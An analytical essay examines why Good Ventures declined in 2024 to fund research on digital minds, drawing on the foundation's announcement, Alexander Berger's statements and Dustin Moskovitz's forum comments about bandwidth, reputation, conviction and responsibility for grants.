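# Good Ventures' 2024 decision not to fund digital minds work, and the donor's reputational risk

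## The funders and the June 2024 decision

Good Ventures is the charitable foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In June 2024 it announced that it would stop funding a handful of small areas of work and, by default, would not take up new ones for a while. One of the new areas it declined was research on digital minds, meaning AI systems or other software that might be conscious, sentient or otherwise morally significant. Good Ventures is by far the largest donor to effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and many supporters of digital minds research belonged to that movement. They disagreed about the reason for the refusal. Some suspected that the donors saw little value in the work, others that they were protecting their reputation. Good Ventures became open to funding the work again in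 October 2025, but this did not settle why it had declined in 2024.

Digital minds research concerns whether a computer system could have moral patienthood, meaning that it is owed moral consideration for its own sake. Most people think a dog has this status and a toaster does not. How to classify a large AI model depends on what consciousness is and what could count as evidence of it in something so unlike an animal, and researchers disagree about both. The 2025 Digital Consciousness Model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, combines several theories of consciousness in one framework for assessing AI systems. Rethink Priorities researchers also estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050. Digital minds researchers worry, among other things, about harm that people might do to AI systems, whereas AI safety, a separate field that Good Ventures has long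 supported, mostly concerns harm that AI systems might do to people.

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, published a long report on consciousness and moral patienthood to help the organisation decide which kinds of beings its grants should take into account. A year earlier its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had defended "hits-based giving", the view that philanthropists should accept that most bold grants will fail, since a few very large successes can make up for the rest, and should be ready to back ideas that look odd to outsiders. Digital minds work seemed to suit this approach because the field was small, strange and neglected.

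### Who recommends and who pays

Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the arrangement to 2011, when Tuna and Moskovitz were launching their foundation and asked GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most effective charities, for advice. Together they began GiveWell Labs, a project that could investigate any cause that seemed unusually promising. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019, and has been Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the money it directed in 2025 at over $1 billion.

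Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy and civil society, that most people had advised the couple to focus on their passions, and that this advice had not helped them much. They decided not to hire their own foundation staff and instead helped build a separate research team, which they intended from the start to serve other donors as well.

Good Ventures has no full-time staff, accepts no unsolicited funding requests, and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. In 2023 it funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, and only about $4 million of grants in other areas that interested it.

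In this period, Open Philanthropy's leaders advised Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide their money between a global health and wellbeing portfolio, which included farm animal welfare, and a global catastrophic risks portfolio, which chiefly covered advanced AI and pandemics. Staff chose focus areas within each portfolio by asking how important a problem was, how much other funders neglected it and how much progress money could buy. Within each focus area, programme staff looked for opportunities, investigated candidates and put proposed grants through an internal review. If a grant passed, Open Philanthropy recommended it to Good Ventures, which made the final decision and supplied the money.

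How much the donors use their final say has varied. In its March 2024 annual review, Open Philanthropy recalled that approval in the very early days consisted of an email to Tuna. Later the couple stepped back, and staff made many decisions on their own. Berger wrote in the same review that Tuna in particular wanted to be more involved, that Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the donors' input. He reminded readers that the organisation does "not ultimately control the distribution of Cari and Dustin's personal resources". He also expected the couple to keep deferring to staff to a degree he thought appropriate, but they did not defer on the June 2024 decision.

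Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are closely connected. Tuna and Moskovitz were founding board members of Open Philanthropy as well as its main funders, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* still lists both of them on its two governing boards, each chaired by Tuna. The important distinction is between the donors and the employees. Good Ventures has no full-time staff, so when it makes a decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, Tuna and Moskovitz are in practice deciding what to do with their own money.

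### One large donor after FTX

For part of 2022, the causes that Open Philanthropy supported seemed likely to have two very large funders. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through his Future Fund, and he supported some of the same organisations as Good Ventures. Then FTX collapsed in late 2022 and its fraud came to light. Some Future Fund grantees had planned around money that never arrived, and others had to return money. Open Philanthropy helped some of them, but it described the remaining funding gap in pandemic prevention and AI risk as sizable.

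The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half over 2022, in large part because Moskovitz still held a great deal of Meta stock, and by March 2024 they had recovered about half of that loss. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, lifted the pause early in 2023 and then applied a stricter standard of cost-effectiveness than before. Researchers in these fields whom Good Ventures would not fund often had no other funder of comparable size to ask. After the June decision, one grant recommender informally estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

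FTX's money had also encouraged Open Philanthropy to make a grant it came to regret, which helped buy Wytham Abbey in Oxford as a venue for workshops and conferences on catastrophic risks. Berger explained in the March 2024 review that he had not objected at the time because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. He had missed how easily people could mock the building as an "effective altruist castle", and how the mockery would hurt people and organisations that had no part in buying it. From then on he wanted a higher bar for grants that might look extravagant or irresponsible and so harm the wider communities associated with Open Philanthropy.

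Three months before the announcement, the head of the advisory body was thinking about reputation and about harm spreading from one grant to a whole movement. But he warned that worry about reputation can leave an organisation unable to decide anything, and he still wanted to make "major bets that can fail outright, even in embarrassing ways". His example, however, was a costly building. A modest grant to philosophers studying machine consciousness might also invite ridicule, but hardly for extravagance.

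### The announcement of 14 June 2024

Good Ventures said it generally planned to keep increasing its grants through Open Philanthropy in its existing focus areas, but would leave "a handful of sub-causes". A sub-cause is a line of grantmaking within a larger focus area, as insect welfare is within farm animal welfare. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 per cent of the foundation's annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area, so no whole programme would close. Good Ventures had already told the grantees immediately affected. It also no longer planned "to expand into new causes in the near term by default".

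Good Ventures attributed the decision to its donors' limited capacity. The foundation had grown quickly as it worked towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, fast enough for its founders to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy had added five programme areas in about two years, by its own count in the March review, and had more than doubled its staff. Good Ventures wrote that working across so many areas and strategies had "stretched us too thin", because each new cause and sub-cause took significant time and energy from its leaders and earlier plans had not adequately allowed for this. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones that its leaders felt "more bought in" to and had enough time and energy to engage with.

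That last sentence contains two separate conditions, since a donor can fully believe in a cause without having time for it. Good Ventures required both belief and time, but did not indicate which condition any particular area had failed to meet.

Good Ventures apologised for any negative impact on the grantees it was leaving and said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". This statement is fairly weak evidence of the donors' private opinion. Taken at face value, it rules out that they had examined the exited work and found it poor, but a considerate funder would write the same in nearly any circumstances, since a foundation that ends a grant has no reason to damage the grantee's chances with the next donor.

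Good Ventures also recognised that it was very likely "leaving significant opportunities for impact on the table". This was an awkward concession for a foundation whose declared aim is to do as much good as it can, and courtesy did not require it. It suggests that the donors accepted, at least in general, that some of what they were giving up was worth funding. They hoped that other donors would take on some of these opportunities, and that the fields would be healthier in the long run with more than one source of money.

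Good Ventures also wrote that it, and not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger confirmed this when he shared the statement with the EA community the same day. In the discussion that followed, he added that Good Ventures had not relied on his organisation to weigh the costs and benefits in this case.

Berger went further than the foundation in his remarks. He apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to foresee it. He described Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as still deeply aligned. He called heavy dependence on a single funder a structural risk, especially in work on catastrophic risks. He thought more donors would also help Good Ventures by reducing the time and energy it spent as such a disproportionately large funder. Open Philanthropy had always meant to serve other donors once it had found enough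 good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets. It would now do so sooner, and Berger advertised for someone to lead the effort.

Berger also warned that Open Philanthropy would now apply a higher bar to any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited bandwidth. Moskovitz used "bandwidth", which became the central word in the dispute, for everything the donors had in short supply besides money, including energy, attention, tolerance of stress and political influence. Programme officers now had to estimate both how much good a grant would do per dollar and how much of the donors' bandwidth it would use. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still fund what it believed most effective, Berger answered that staff had never been entirely free agents, that they would now be somewhat more constrained, and that they would disagree about how serious the constraint was.

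Berger gave research on the potential moral patienthood of digital minds as an example of a possible new focus area that his staff had been interested in exploring but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. He then invited anyone who might want to fund such work to get in touch. Good Ventures itself had not named any particular field.

### What 5 per cent comes to

Neither announcement included a dollar figure for the exits, but published totals give a ceiling. Open Philanthropy reports in its press kit that it directed more than $640 million in 2024. Five per cent of $640 million is $32 million.

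That total includes other donors' money, and Good Ventures was referring to its own grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 put other donors' share at about 15 per cent of the funds it raised or directed. If the same proportion holds for the $640 million, Good Ventures' part was $544 million, and 5 per cent of that is about $27 million. Coefficient Giving (2025), the announcement of the organisation's new name, puts the amount from donors other than Good Ventures at more than $100 million in 2024, which leaves at most about $540 million. If the foundation meant the previous year, the result is similar, since its 2023 grants came to $579 million and 5 per cent of that is about $29 million.

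So the exits amounted to less than about $30 million a year, and perhaps much less. "Less than 5 per cent" is an upper limit, and Good Ventures did not disclose the exact figure.

The 10 per cent limit for each focus area works the same way. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and the exits could have removed up to $5 million from an area of that size. Percentages of the donor's budget don't show that a sum which is a minor adjustment for Good Ventures can be most of the income of a group of researchers who depend on funding for one sub-cause.

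The 5 per cent figure is even less informative about digital minds. Declining to open a new area does not reduce existing grants, so the figure excludes whatever Good Ventures might have spent there in 2025 or 2026. It therefore cannot show whether the refusal was a small matter or a large one.

### Exit and non-entry

Good Ventures largely declined to start funding digital minds research, rather than ending funding that already existed. Berger described an area that staff had wanted to explore but the donor would not fund. People often call this "defunding", which is mostly inaccurate, although at least one organisation, Rethink Priorities, appears to have lost money for work on digital sentience when Good Ventures changed its approach.

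When Good Ventures wrote that its decision did not reflect "the value of their work", it meant the work of the grantees it was leaving. Most people who hoped to study digital minds were not grantees in that area, so strictly the reassurance did not apply to them. The later passage about leaving opportunities on the table does apply to them, because it covers causes never taken up as much as causes dropped.

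When a funder leaves a field, there is some reason to ask what it disliked, because it has usually seen some results and is ending a relationship. There is less reason to ask this when a funder never enters a field, since foundations never take up most of the ideas that reach them. Under a general freeze on new causes, a field can go unfunded without anyone having formed a low opinion of it.

Good Ventures had written that this freeze applied "by default", however, and Open Philanthropy did start new work. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that it had launched a forecasting programme that year and begun looking for someone to lead another on economic growth in low- and middle-income countries, with at least $30 million to grant over three years. The two programmes are weaker evidence of exceptions than they appear, because part of the forecasting work may have begun before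 June and an outside donor, the Livelihood Impact Fund, had agreed to help expand the growth programme. Still, since the freeze allowed exceptions, it does not fully explain why digital minds research was left out, given that the field had advocates on the staff and would have cost little.

The other affected areas are only partly known. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list, although readers asked for one because other donors could not fill gaps they did not know about. The list that people usually repeat comes from a commenter on Berger's post, who named wild animal welfare, the welfare of all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds, and gene editing. The commenter said these were the areas they knew about, and thought the list was nearly complete for animal work but said they knew less about other fields. Another reader asked where the information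 came from.

Parts of the commenter's list have better support, since Berger had named digital minds himself and Moskovitz used insect welfare as an example in the same discussion. But the list mixes areas Good Ventures was leaving with areas it had decided not to enter, and it was almost certainly incomplete. When Good Ventures changed its position in October 2025, the areas it became willing to consider included right-of-centre AI policy and some research on long-range strategy and the future, neither of which the commenter had mentioned. The four entries are only what one well-informed person had heard, so a pattern among them (for example, that all are rather strange or easy to ridicule) may not hold for everything Good Ventures had ruled out.

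### Four explanations

The announcements are compatible with at least four accounts of why Good Ventures declined to fund digital minds research.

One possible explanation is that Tuna and Moskovitz doubted the work's merit. They may have thought that the research was unlikely to discover anything, or that the moral status of software was not a serious concern. The phrase "more bought in" could mean this. Any such doubt was the donors' own, since the staff whose job was to compare causes had wanted to explore this one. The foundation's kind words about its grantees are weak evidence against this explanation, and its admission about lost opportunities is somewhat stronger evidence against it. A record of the donors disputing the research itself, or discouraging others from funding it, would support the explanation.

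Outsiders first attributed the decision to concern about reputational risk, the chance that a grant harms how outsiders see the donor or the causes associated with the donor. A donor might think digital minds research is valuable and still expect it to make AI safety, or EA, look absurd to legislators and journalists. Neither announcement mentioned reputation. Berger had written about it at length in March, as the Wytham Abbey case shows, but he did not make the June decision. If this explanation is right, the donors' worry should depend on how a field looks from outside, regardless of its quality. Whether the worry was well founded is a separate question.

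Good Ventures attributed the decision to a shortage of attention. Much of the work of taking on a new cause does not depend on how much money the cause will receive. Somebody has to learn what the field is about, who the serious people in it are and what could go wrong, and this may take as much time for a cause that will receive $2 million a year as for one that will receive $50 million. A donor with plenty of money but little time will therefore drop or refuse small causes first. This explanation is consistent with a set of exits worth less than 5 per cent of the budget, and it does not imply a low opinion of any cause on the list. It accounts less well for the new programmes of 2024, unless those needed less of the donors' attention or seemed to them more worth the effort.

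Another possible motive is unwillingness to answer for work one does not personally endorse. Most large foundations separate the donor's convictions from the judgement of professional staff, and for years this couple had given Open Philanthropy's staff wide discretion. Someone can accept an adviser's estimate that a grant is a good bet and still not want to be responsible for it. Such a donor may have no settled view of the research, or may even suspect that the adviser is right, so the motive differs from doubt about the work's merit. It also differs from fear for reputation, because it would persist if no journalist ever noticed the grant. A donor with this motive should be glad if someone who believes in the work funds it. Good Ventures and Berger both invited other donors to contribute, though a donor short of time or worried about headlines would have had reason to do the same.

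These motives can act together, and it may not be possible to separate them completely. Controversy takes up time, and a grant is harder to defend for someone who was never convinced of it. A donor who has repeatedly had to defend such grants may begin to expect an argument over every unusual proposal. A modest doubt about the research, too small to decide the matter alone, could then be enough to make the work seem not worth the attention it demanded.

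## The reasons the donor gave

Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments under Berger's post, in far more detail than the official statement did. Readers kept shortening them to "PR risk", until he asked them to use his actual words. His wording matters, and so does the order of his comments, because he revised some of what he wrote as the argument went on.

Moskovitz has since deleted his forum account, so his comments there now appear as anonymous. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), an Aceso Under Glass podcast episode about the dispute, points out that other people's anonymous comments appear there too. An older copy of his profile shows ten of his comments under his name. Most of his other comments are identifiable because people who replied addressed or quoted him by name.

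### The charge of euphemism

One reader asked why digital minds work would use so much more of the donors' bandwidth than technical AI safety grants. The reader said the explanation made no sense without more detail, and that "limited capacity" looked like a polite way to avoid admitting that the donors were not "bought in".

Oliver Habryka, an affected grantee, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a group concerned with clear reasoning that overlaps heavily with EA. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Tuna and Moskovitz did not think the work was valuable and Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. Separately, he guessed that the two donors had strong opinions about anything that would damage their public reputation, or that was "generally 'weird' in a way that might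 impose more costs" on them.

Moskovitz rejected the suggestion that he saw no value in the work, writing, "I generally believe they are all valuable (in expectation anyway)." A grant's value in expectation is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. A project with a one-in-twenty chance of producing 1,000 units of good, and otherwise nothing, is worth 50 units in expectation. Moskovitz could therefore believe what he wrote and still expect most digital minds research to produce nothing, or think that other grants were better. "They" referred to every area under discussion, so he was not giving a considered judgment of digital minds in particular.

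He then told Habryka that the guess about reputation and weirdness was "basically right", except that in his view the harm extended to the movement and the EA brand as well as to him and his wife. He gave the example of digital minds, writing that work on them encourages the idea that AI safety is about "consciousness-driven catalysts ('Terminator scenarios')", when this is only one of many ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. People who work on AI safety usually argue that a system need not be conscious to be dangerous, since it could do enormous harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Moskovitz seems to have worried that if the same donor funded both machine consciousness research and AI safety, people would assume that the case for AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious.

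Moskovitz later took back his agreement with Habryka. He added a bracketed note that what he had thought he was affirming "seems to be universally misunderstood by readers". When another participant remarked that his reason seemed to have shifted from reputation to limited capacity, he explained that he had been answering the second half of Habryka's sentence. He had been pleased to see the words after "or", which he read as widening the subject beyond reputation. Habryka's later comments convinced him that Habryka had meant only public relations, and that he had been wrong to agree. He wrote that he felt "incapable of being heard correctly" and would stop, and afterwards added an apology for his frustration.

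Habryka replied that he had not meant only public relations, or had meant it in a broad sense that included most of the other drawbacks. So the two men disagreed less about what the sentence meant than Moskovitz had supposed, and the retraction seems to rest partly on a misreading. Moskovitz never wrote that the point about *Terminator* was false, but he insisted that it was "not about reputation". That is hard to accept if reputational risk includes harm to the reputation of causes a donor supports. A legislator who comes to believe that AI safety is about conscious robots thinks less of it. Moskovitz may have meant that his own reputation was not at stake. In another comment, he said he had raised the subject to show that his motives were not all personal or selfish.

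In the same comment he wrote that he had not meant to argue against digital minds work, and said of digital minds that he would "explicitly see them as within the circle of moral concern". As he understood it, the field did not need much money at this stage. He hoped it would find a funder who would "also engage with the intellectual and comms work", and said that Good Ventures was "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

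One participant found this puzzling, because if digital minds research harmed the whole movement's image, it would do so no matter who paid for it. Other donors might even be less careful than Good Ventures about the effect on AI safety. News reports already described Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, as an EA project whether or not Open Philanthropy was paying for it.

Moskovitz answered that "PR risk" was an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said that spreading risky work across several funders sometimes reduced some of the risks, and that it also divided the work of making decisions, persuading people and defending the result. He conceded part of the objection by not claiming that a second donor would protect the movement's image. But a donor who cared only about that image would want nobody to fund the work, and Moskovitz described himself as "explicitly pro-funding by others". That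 position makes more sense if another donor could take on much of the burden that concerned him.

### Costs other than money

Moskovitz called the resources that made up bandwidth "more finite than capital". He said that capital had come to feel almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had mistakenly assumed everything else was almost infinite too. He now thought AI safety deserved more of these scarcer resources from Good Ventures, at least for the time being.

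The plainest reason Moskovitz gave was his limited attention. Habryka had asked him to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work reduced the risk from AI, or to evaluate it himself if he had the time. "Indeed, if I have the time is precisely the problem," Moskovitz replied, adding that he could not know everyone in the community. According to Open Philanthropy's short biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*, he was also chief executive of the software company Asana until 2025. Such a demanding job makes his shortage of time easy to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had none to spare for a small research field.

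Moskovitz also worried about political retaliation. In June 2024, five months before the presidential election, he wrote of "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", and called that work a stressful side hustle. He presented the anxiety as something he had chosen to accept because he believed in the work, but it used up some of his limited tolerance for stress and left less for things he believed in less.

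Another reason was the work of defending decisions, much of it to EAs. Moskovitz refused to go through individual decisions because every further detail would become "additional attack surface area". In computer security, a system's attack surface is everything an intruder could try to get in through. Moskovitz later explained that he meant attacks from EAs, not from hostile journalists as readers had assumed. These EAs, whose attitude he summed up as "give an inch, fight a mile", wanted to argue about where he had drawn each boundary and were writing to him privately as well as in the comments.

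This complicates the reputational explanation. The donor partly wanted to escape argument with people who shared most of his aims, and he would have faced that burden even if no newspaper had ever mentioned digital minds. His decision was meant to save him from argument but set off a long one, and his refusal to give details made people more suspicious.

Moskovitz expressed the most feeling about being responsible for other people's conduct. He did not want to see "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discover that he had paid for it. He did not name anyone. He objected to what he saw as the rationalists' excessive decoupling, the habit of judging a person's idea on one question while setting aside their views on others. He thought this had turned into "a kind of purity test", in which the community welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one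 view that was both contrarian and true. Habryka answered that rationalists are very selective about whom they respect, and that declining to dismiss someone over one offensive opinion is very different from welcoming them.

The complaint about the rationalists has little to do with machine consciousness, whichever of them was right about it. A philosopher does not give anyone a platform by studying whether AI systems could suffer. Moskovitz did not connect digital minds research with political retaliation either. The burdens he explicitly tied to it were the confusion with *Terminator* and the intellectual and communications work that a responsible funder would have to do. His other reasons explain why he had little capacity left when his advisers proposed another new field.

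### Low conviction and high pain

Moskovitz said that Good Ventures had been fighting too many battles, and that it had mainly cut areas near the intersection of "low conviction + highest pain potential". Conviction here means how strongly the donors themselves, rather than their advisers, believe in a line of work. He repeated that the pain went beyond reputational risk.

Under this rule, an area risked losing funding if it was likely to hurt the donor and he also had little conviction in it. The national political work could hurt him a great deal, but he kept funding it because his conviction was high. Grants he felt lukewarm about could also keep their funding if nobody argued over them. He could therefore tell critics that Good Ventures would still fund "a lot of weird things", because weirdness made an area more likely to hurt him but did not by itself determine whether he would fund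 it.

Moskovitz explained his low conviction most fully when discussing insect welfare. He wrote that the question was whether to fund it instead of work for chickens, cows or pigs. Although he had been thinking about it for a long time, he wrote, "I think I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet". He would much rather see someone who felt strongly about it "take the wheel". The sums were small but kept adding up, and farm animal welfare contained more and more small areas like this.

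Moskovitz had limited doubts about the merit of the insect grants. He was not persuaded that they were a better use of resources than grants for larger animals, and after much thought he had run out of patience with funding work he was unsure about. He did not claim that insects cannot suffer or that the grants achieved nothing. So in at least one area he was leaving, his shortage of attention was connected to his doubt about the work. He made this connection himself when he wrote that he spends some energy on nearly every cause, and that the energy is harder to spend where he lacks conviction.

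He made no similar statement about digital minds. He did not compare the research unfavourably with anything else, or say that he had thought about it for years and remained unconvinced. His conviction was probably low, since he declined the field and applied his general rule to what he gave up. But he announced that rule for areas where Good Ventures was pulling back, and it had largely never entered digital minds, so his low conviction may mean only that nobody had yet made the case to him.

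When asked, in effect, why he did not leave such judgements to his advisers, Moskovitz replied, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." He had disagreed with particular outcomes too often to trust their judgement by default. Good Ventures had first tried to take "a scalpel" to the problem by picking out the individual grants likely to cause trouble. That failed because his impression of a grant when he approved it did not predict well enough how it would turn out. He said he therefore needed to cut in "broad strokes", partly in reply to Habryka's complaint that the new policy looked like a blacklist.

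This admission helps explain why the donors' limited time mattered even though they could delegate, which the official account left unclear. Open Philanthropy existed so that Tuna and Moskovitz would not have to study every field themselves. Another participant asked why they could not also delegate the work of worrying about a field and responding to mistakes in it. Delegating saves little attention if a donor doesn't fully trust the adviser's judgement and feels personally responsible for the results, because he still has to check the adviser's work. Berger had described the two organisations as deeply aligned, which can be true of their aims even if the donor doubts some of the adviser's choices.

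However, Moskovitz expressed this mistrust in an exchange about Lightcone and the rationalists, and he gave no example of poor judgement by Open Philanthropy about digital minds. The field may have suffered because other grants had damaged his trust.

### Responsibility and the Medium essay

A sympathetic participant suggested that critics had misread Moskovitz by concentrating on publicity. In the participant's view, Moskovitz wanted to stop funding things he did not endorse because he thought that doing things well and answering for their consequences mattered in themselves. That would make him in this respect a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do, rather than a utilitarian, who judges an action by how much good it produces overall. Habryka doubted this because Moskovitz kept returning to concrete downsides. He thought Moskovitz was closer to believing that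 each grant he did not endorse used up social and political capital and obliged him to defend it.

Moskovitz accepted part of the sympathetic reading, writing that endorsement described some of it but not everything. He told Habryka that he had long taken for granted that he would not live up to Habryka's values, and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

An essay Moskovitz published early in 2024, several months before the decision, lends this some support. In *Works in Progress*, which Good Ventures presents as reflections on what he had learned in 15 years of philanthropy, he wrote that utilitarianism often guides his thinking, especially about giving, but that uncertainty makes it of little use in many situations. From day to day he relies on "something more like virtue ethics", with fixed limits on what he will do. He gave the example of obeying the law without working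 out each time whether breaking it would lead to a better result. Part of the essay discusses Bankman-Fried under a heading about overconfident EAs.

When a participant in the June discussion complained that some people treated Open Philanthropy's priorities as settled conclusions about what is most effective, Moskovitz pointed to this essay for his views on how confident anyone should be. The essay shows that he did not invent his unease about following calculations wherever they lead in order to excuse the cuts. But the refusal does not follow from the essay. Someone with these views about uncertainty might reject digital minds research as too speculative, or might fund it because he is uncertain whether AI systems matter morally.

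The principle affected what he was prepared to give up. Moskovitz said that after much introspection he preferred to forgo potential value, and that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV". EV is expected value, which he had also granted in his first reply to Habryka. A strict utilitarian with money left over would treat positive expected value as a reason to fund something, but Moskovitz was saying that it was not enough for him.

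### Why an intermediary would not help

One participant suggested that if Good Ventures was worried about responsibility for its grants, it could create endowments. It would give a large sum once to a legally independent organisation, which would then make its own grants. If the organisation funded something strange, Good Ventures could answer that the whole purpose of the endowment was to let others make such decisions.

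Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him, "quite correctly" in his later view, that it was naive to expect critics to accept the answer. He wrote that the world holds Good Ventures responsible for whatever its decisions lead to, "regardless of who made intermediate decisions".

As evidence, Moskovitz cited the case of Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney who later faced a recall vote. Moskovitz wrote that people in the city knew him and his wife as Boudin's supporters and largely reviled them for it. By his account, he had not voted for Boudin or in the recall. The only connection was a 2019 Good Ventures grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this helped a little but did not substantially change the story.

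This is a fairly persuasive argument about blame, because the link was so thin. But the couple's other giving made the story easier to believe than it would have been about most donors. Open Philanthropy had recommended that Tuna personally contribute $30,000 to Run, George, Run, an effort to build support for a reform-minded candidate for district attorney of Los Angeles. People who knew that the couple had supported one such prosecutor's campaign might not have checked carefully whether they had supported another. An endowment for digital minds research would have no comparable history.

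Criticism of the couple's criminal justice giving also outlasted their direct involvement. Open Philanthropy moved that work into a separate organisation, Just Impact, and later renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Fox News still reported criticism of Coefficient Giving, and of Moskovitz and Tuna as its main funders, over years of grants to what it called "radical projects", though it mentioned the separation. This fits Moskovitz's view that legal distance gives little protection, but it is not a direct test because many of the grants predated the separation. It also suggests that leaving an area does little to end the blame for past grants, in which case a donor can reliably avoid that blame only by never funding the area.

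Habryka agreed that critics would still blame Good Ventures for whatever an endowment funded. He favoured endowments anyway because they would create real independence among funders, which Moskovitz said he wanted. Moskovitz was sympathetic and thought he might return to the idea in some years if there proved to be no other way to get a plurality of donors.

This argument is in some tension with Moskovitz's hope that another donor would take on digital minds. If outsiders ignore who decided what, they may also ignore which member of a movement paid, in which case a second donor could not do much about how the public saw him. Moskovitz had noticed this, writing that having another large foundation in the field had not protected him from FTX's disgrace, since outsiders saw him as simply another "adherent of SBF's worldview".

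Public opinion was only part of Moskovitz's concern. He wrote that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation, but he cared about what he himself was responsible for, which depended partly on whose money paid for a grant. As he saw it, he would have been responsible for an endowment paid for with his money, but not for another donor's grant to the same researchers. This is also why he wanted control over Good Ventures' grants but not over everyone else's. He said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, and that he appeared to have power over unusual causes because they lacked other funders.

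### An attention budget

It may seem contradictory to call an area valuable, admit that it is cheap, and still refuse to fund it. An invented example shows that it need not be. Suppose a donor has plenty of money but only 100 hours a year in which to oversee grants, and is considering three strategies:

| Strategy | Units of good | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 15 | 30 |

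All three together need 130 hours, so the donor has to drop one. Without C the donor achieves 100 units of good, without B 75, and without A 55. The donor therefore drops C and loses 15 units, despite having the money to fund it. More money wouldn't help, but C could be kept if the donor had another 30 hours, or if another donor had 30 hours to spend on it.

C would also be worth keeping if it took less time. Suppose the donor can trim B, and loses good from it in proportion to the hours cut. B produces 0.8 units an hour (40 divided by 50), so C's 15 units would justify taking at most 18.75 hours from B. C takes 30 hours, which would mean losing 24 units from B. If it took 12 hours, the donor would lose only 9.6 units and should keep C.

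Suppose C needs only 12 hours, and the adviser estimates its value at 15 units but the donor privately believes it is 8. By the donor's estimate, moving the hours to C would give up 9.6 units to gain 8, so the donor drops C. The donor can truthfully say that C is valuable and that there was no time for it, but would have moved the hours if they had shared the adviser's estimate.

A donor can turn down work both because he lacks the capacity for it and because he doubts it. Moskovitz's remarks about insect welfare describe a donor in roughly this position. Nobody outside Good Ventures knows what numbers, if any, he would have put on digital minds research, or how many hours he thought it would take.

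### Why digital minds in particular

The reader who first asked why this field should need more attention than technical AI safety never received a direct answer. Part of one is available from simple arithmetic, since the time needed to learn about a field does not shrink with its budget. If digital minds research took 30 hours a year to oversee $2 million of grants, and technical AI safety took 50 hours for the roughly $50 million that Open Philanthropy committed in 2024, the small field would use 15 hours per million dollars and the large one a single hour. (The hours and the $2 million are invented.)

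But that reasoning applies equally to every small field, including small lines of work that Good Ventures kept. For a donor with more money than time, the good produced per hour is a better measure than hours per dollar. A small field can do very well by this measure if its research is important enough, and Open Philanthropy's staff presumably thought digital minds research might be, since they wanted to explore it.

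The intellectual and communications work that Moskovitz mentioned might really be greater for digital minds. Someone funding studies of machine consciousness has to judge work in a field where the experts disagree about basic questions, and then explain to a sceptical public why it is worth doing. Technical AI safety also has contested foundations, and it faces far more political opposition. But Open Philanthropy had been funding it for years and had specialist staff for it, so the donors had already done much of the work of getting to know it. This would explain why they were readier to continue with AI safety than to start on digital minds, although it would be an equally strong reason not to start any other new programme.

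Of everything Moskovitz wrote, his point about *Terminator* best explains why he would single out digital minds. It was that this field in particular might harm AI safety, the cause he had decided to put first. A donor who believed this would have a reason to avoid digital minds research that did not apply to, say, economic growth or forecasting. Habryka told him that he would be very surprised if the research really attracted harmful publicity. But Moskovitz withdrew the *Terminator* passage. His remaining comments explain well why Good Ventures wanted to do fewer things, but they give little reason why digital minds should be among the things it declined.

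He left this gap at least partly on purpose. He had told readers that he would choose to be "less legible" and would not discuss specific decisions. He may have had a particular reason that he thought would provoke further argument, or he may simply have been too tired to take on another proposal.

### How much his own account can establish

Some of what Moskovitz wrote deserves more weight than the rest because it was uncomfortable to say. He told a forum full of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. He also admitted to these readers, who treat expected value as the main reason to fund anything, that he would turn down work with positive expected value. If he had wanted only to look good to them, he would have left out both remarks. His statement that all the areas were valuable deserves less weight, because a polite donor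 would have said it in any case. The same is true of Good Ventures' assurance that the exits did not reflect on the value of grantees' work.

Moskovitz placed digital minds within the circle of moral concern, which was more than courtesy required, especially for someone worried about seeming strange. He could have defended the refusal more easily by dismissing the subject. His remarks are therefore good evidence that he did not regard the moral status of AI systems as a silly question. They are much weaker evidence of what he thought about the research, since someone can be sure that a question matters and still doubt that a few philosophers with a grant will make progress on it. He did not discuss their prospects.

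The donor's list of reasons also does not show how much each one counted. Judging that would require knowing what he would have done if the field had been just as demanding but uncontroversial, or controversial but easy to oversee. Nobody asked him in those terms. He may not have known the answer, since people who have several reasons for a decision do not usually find out which ones were necessary.

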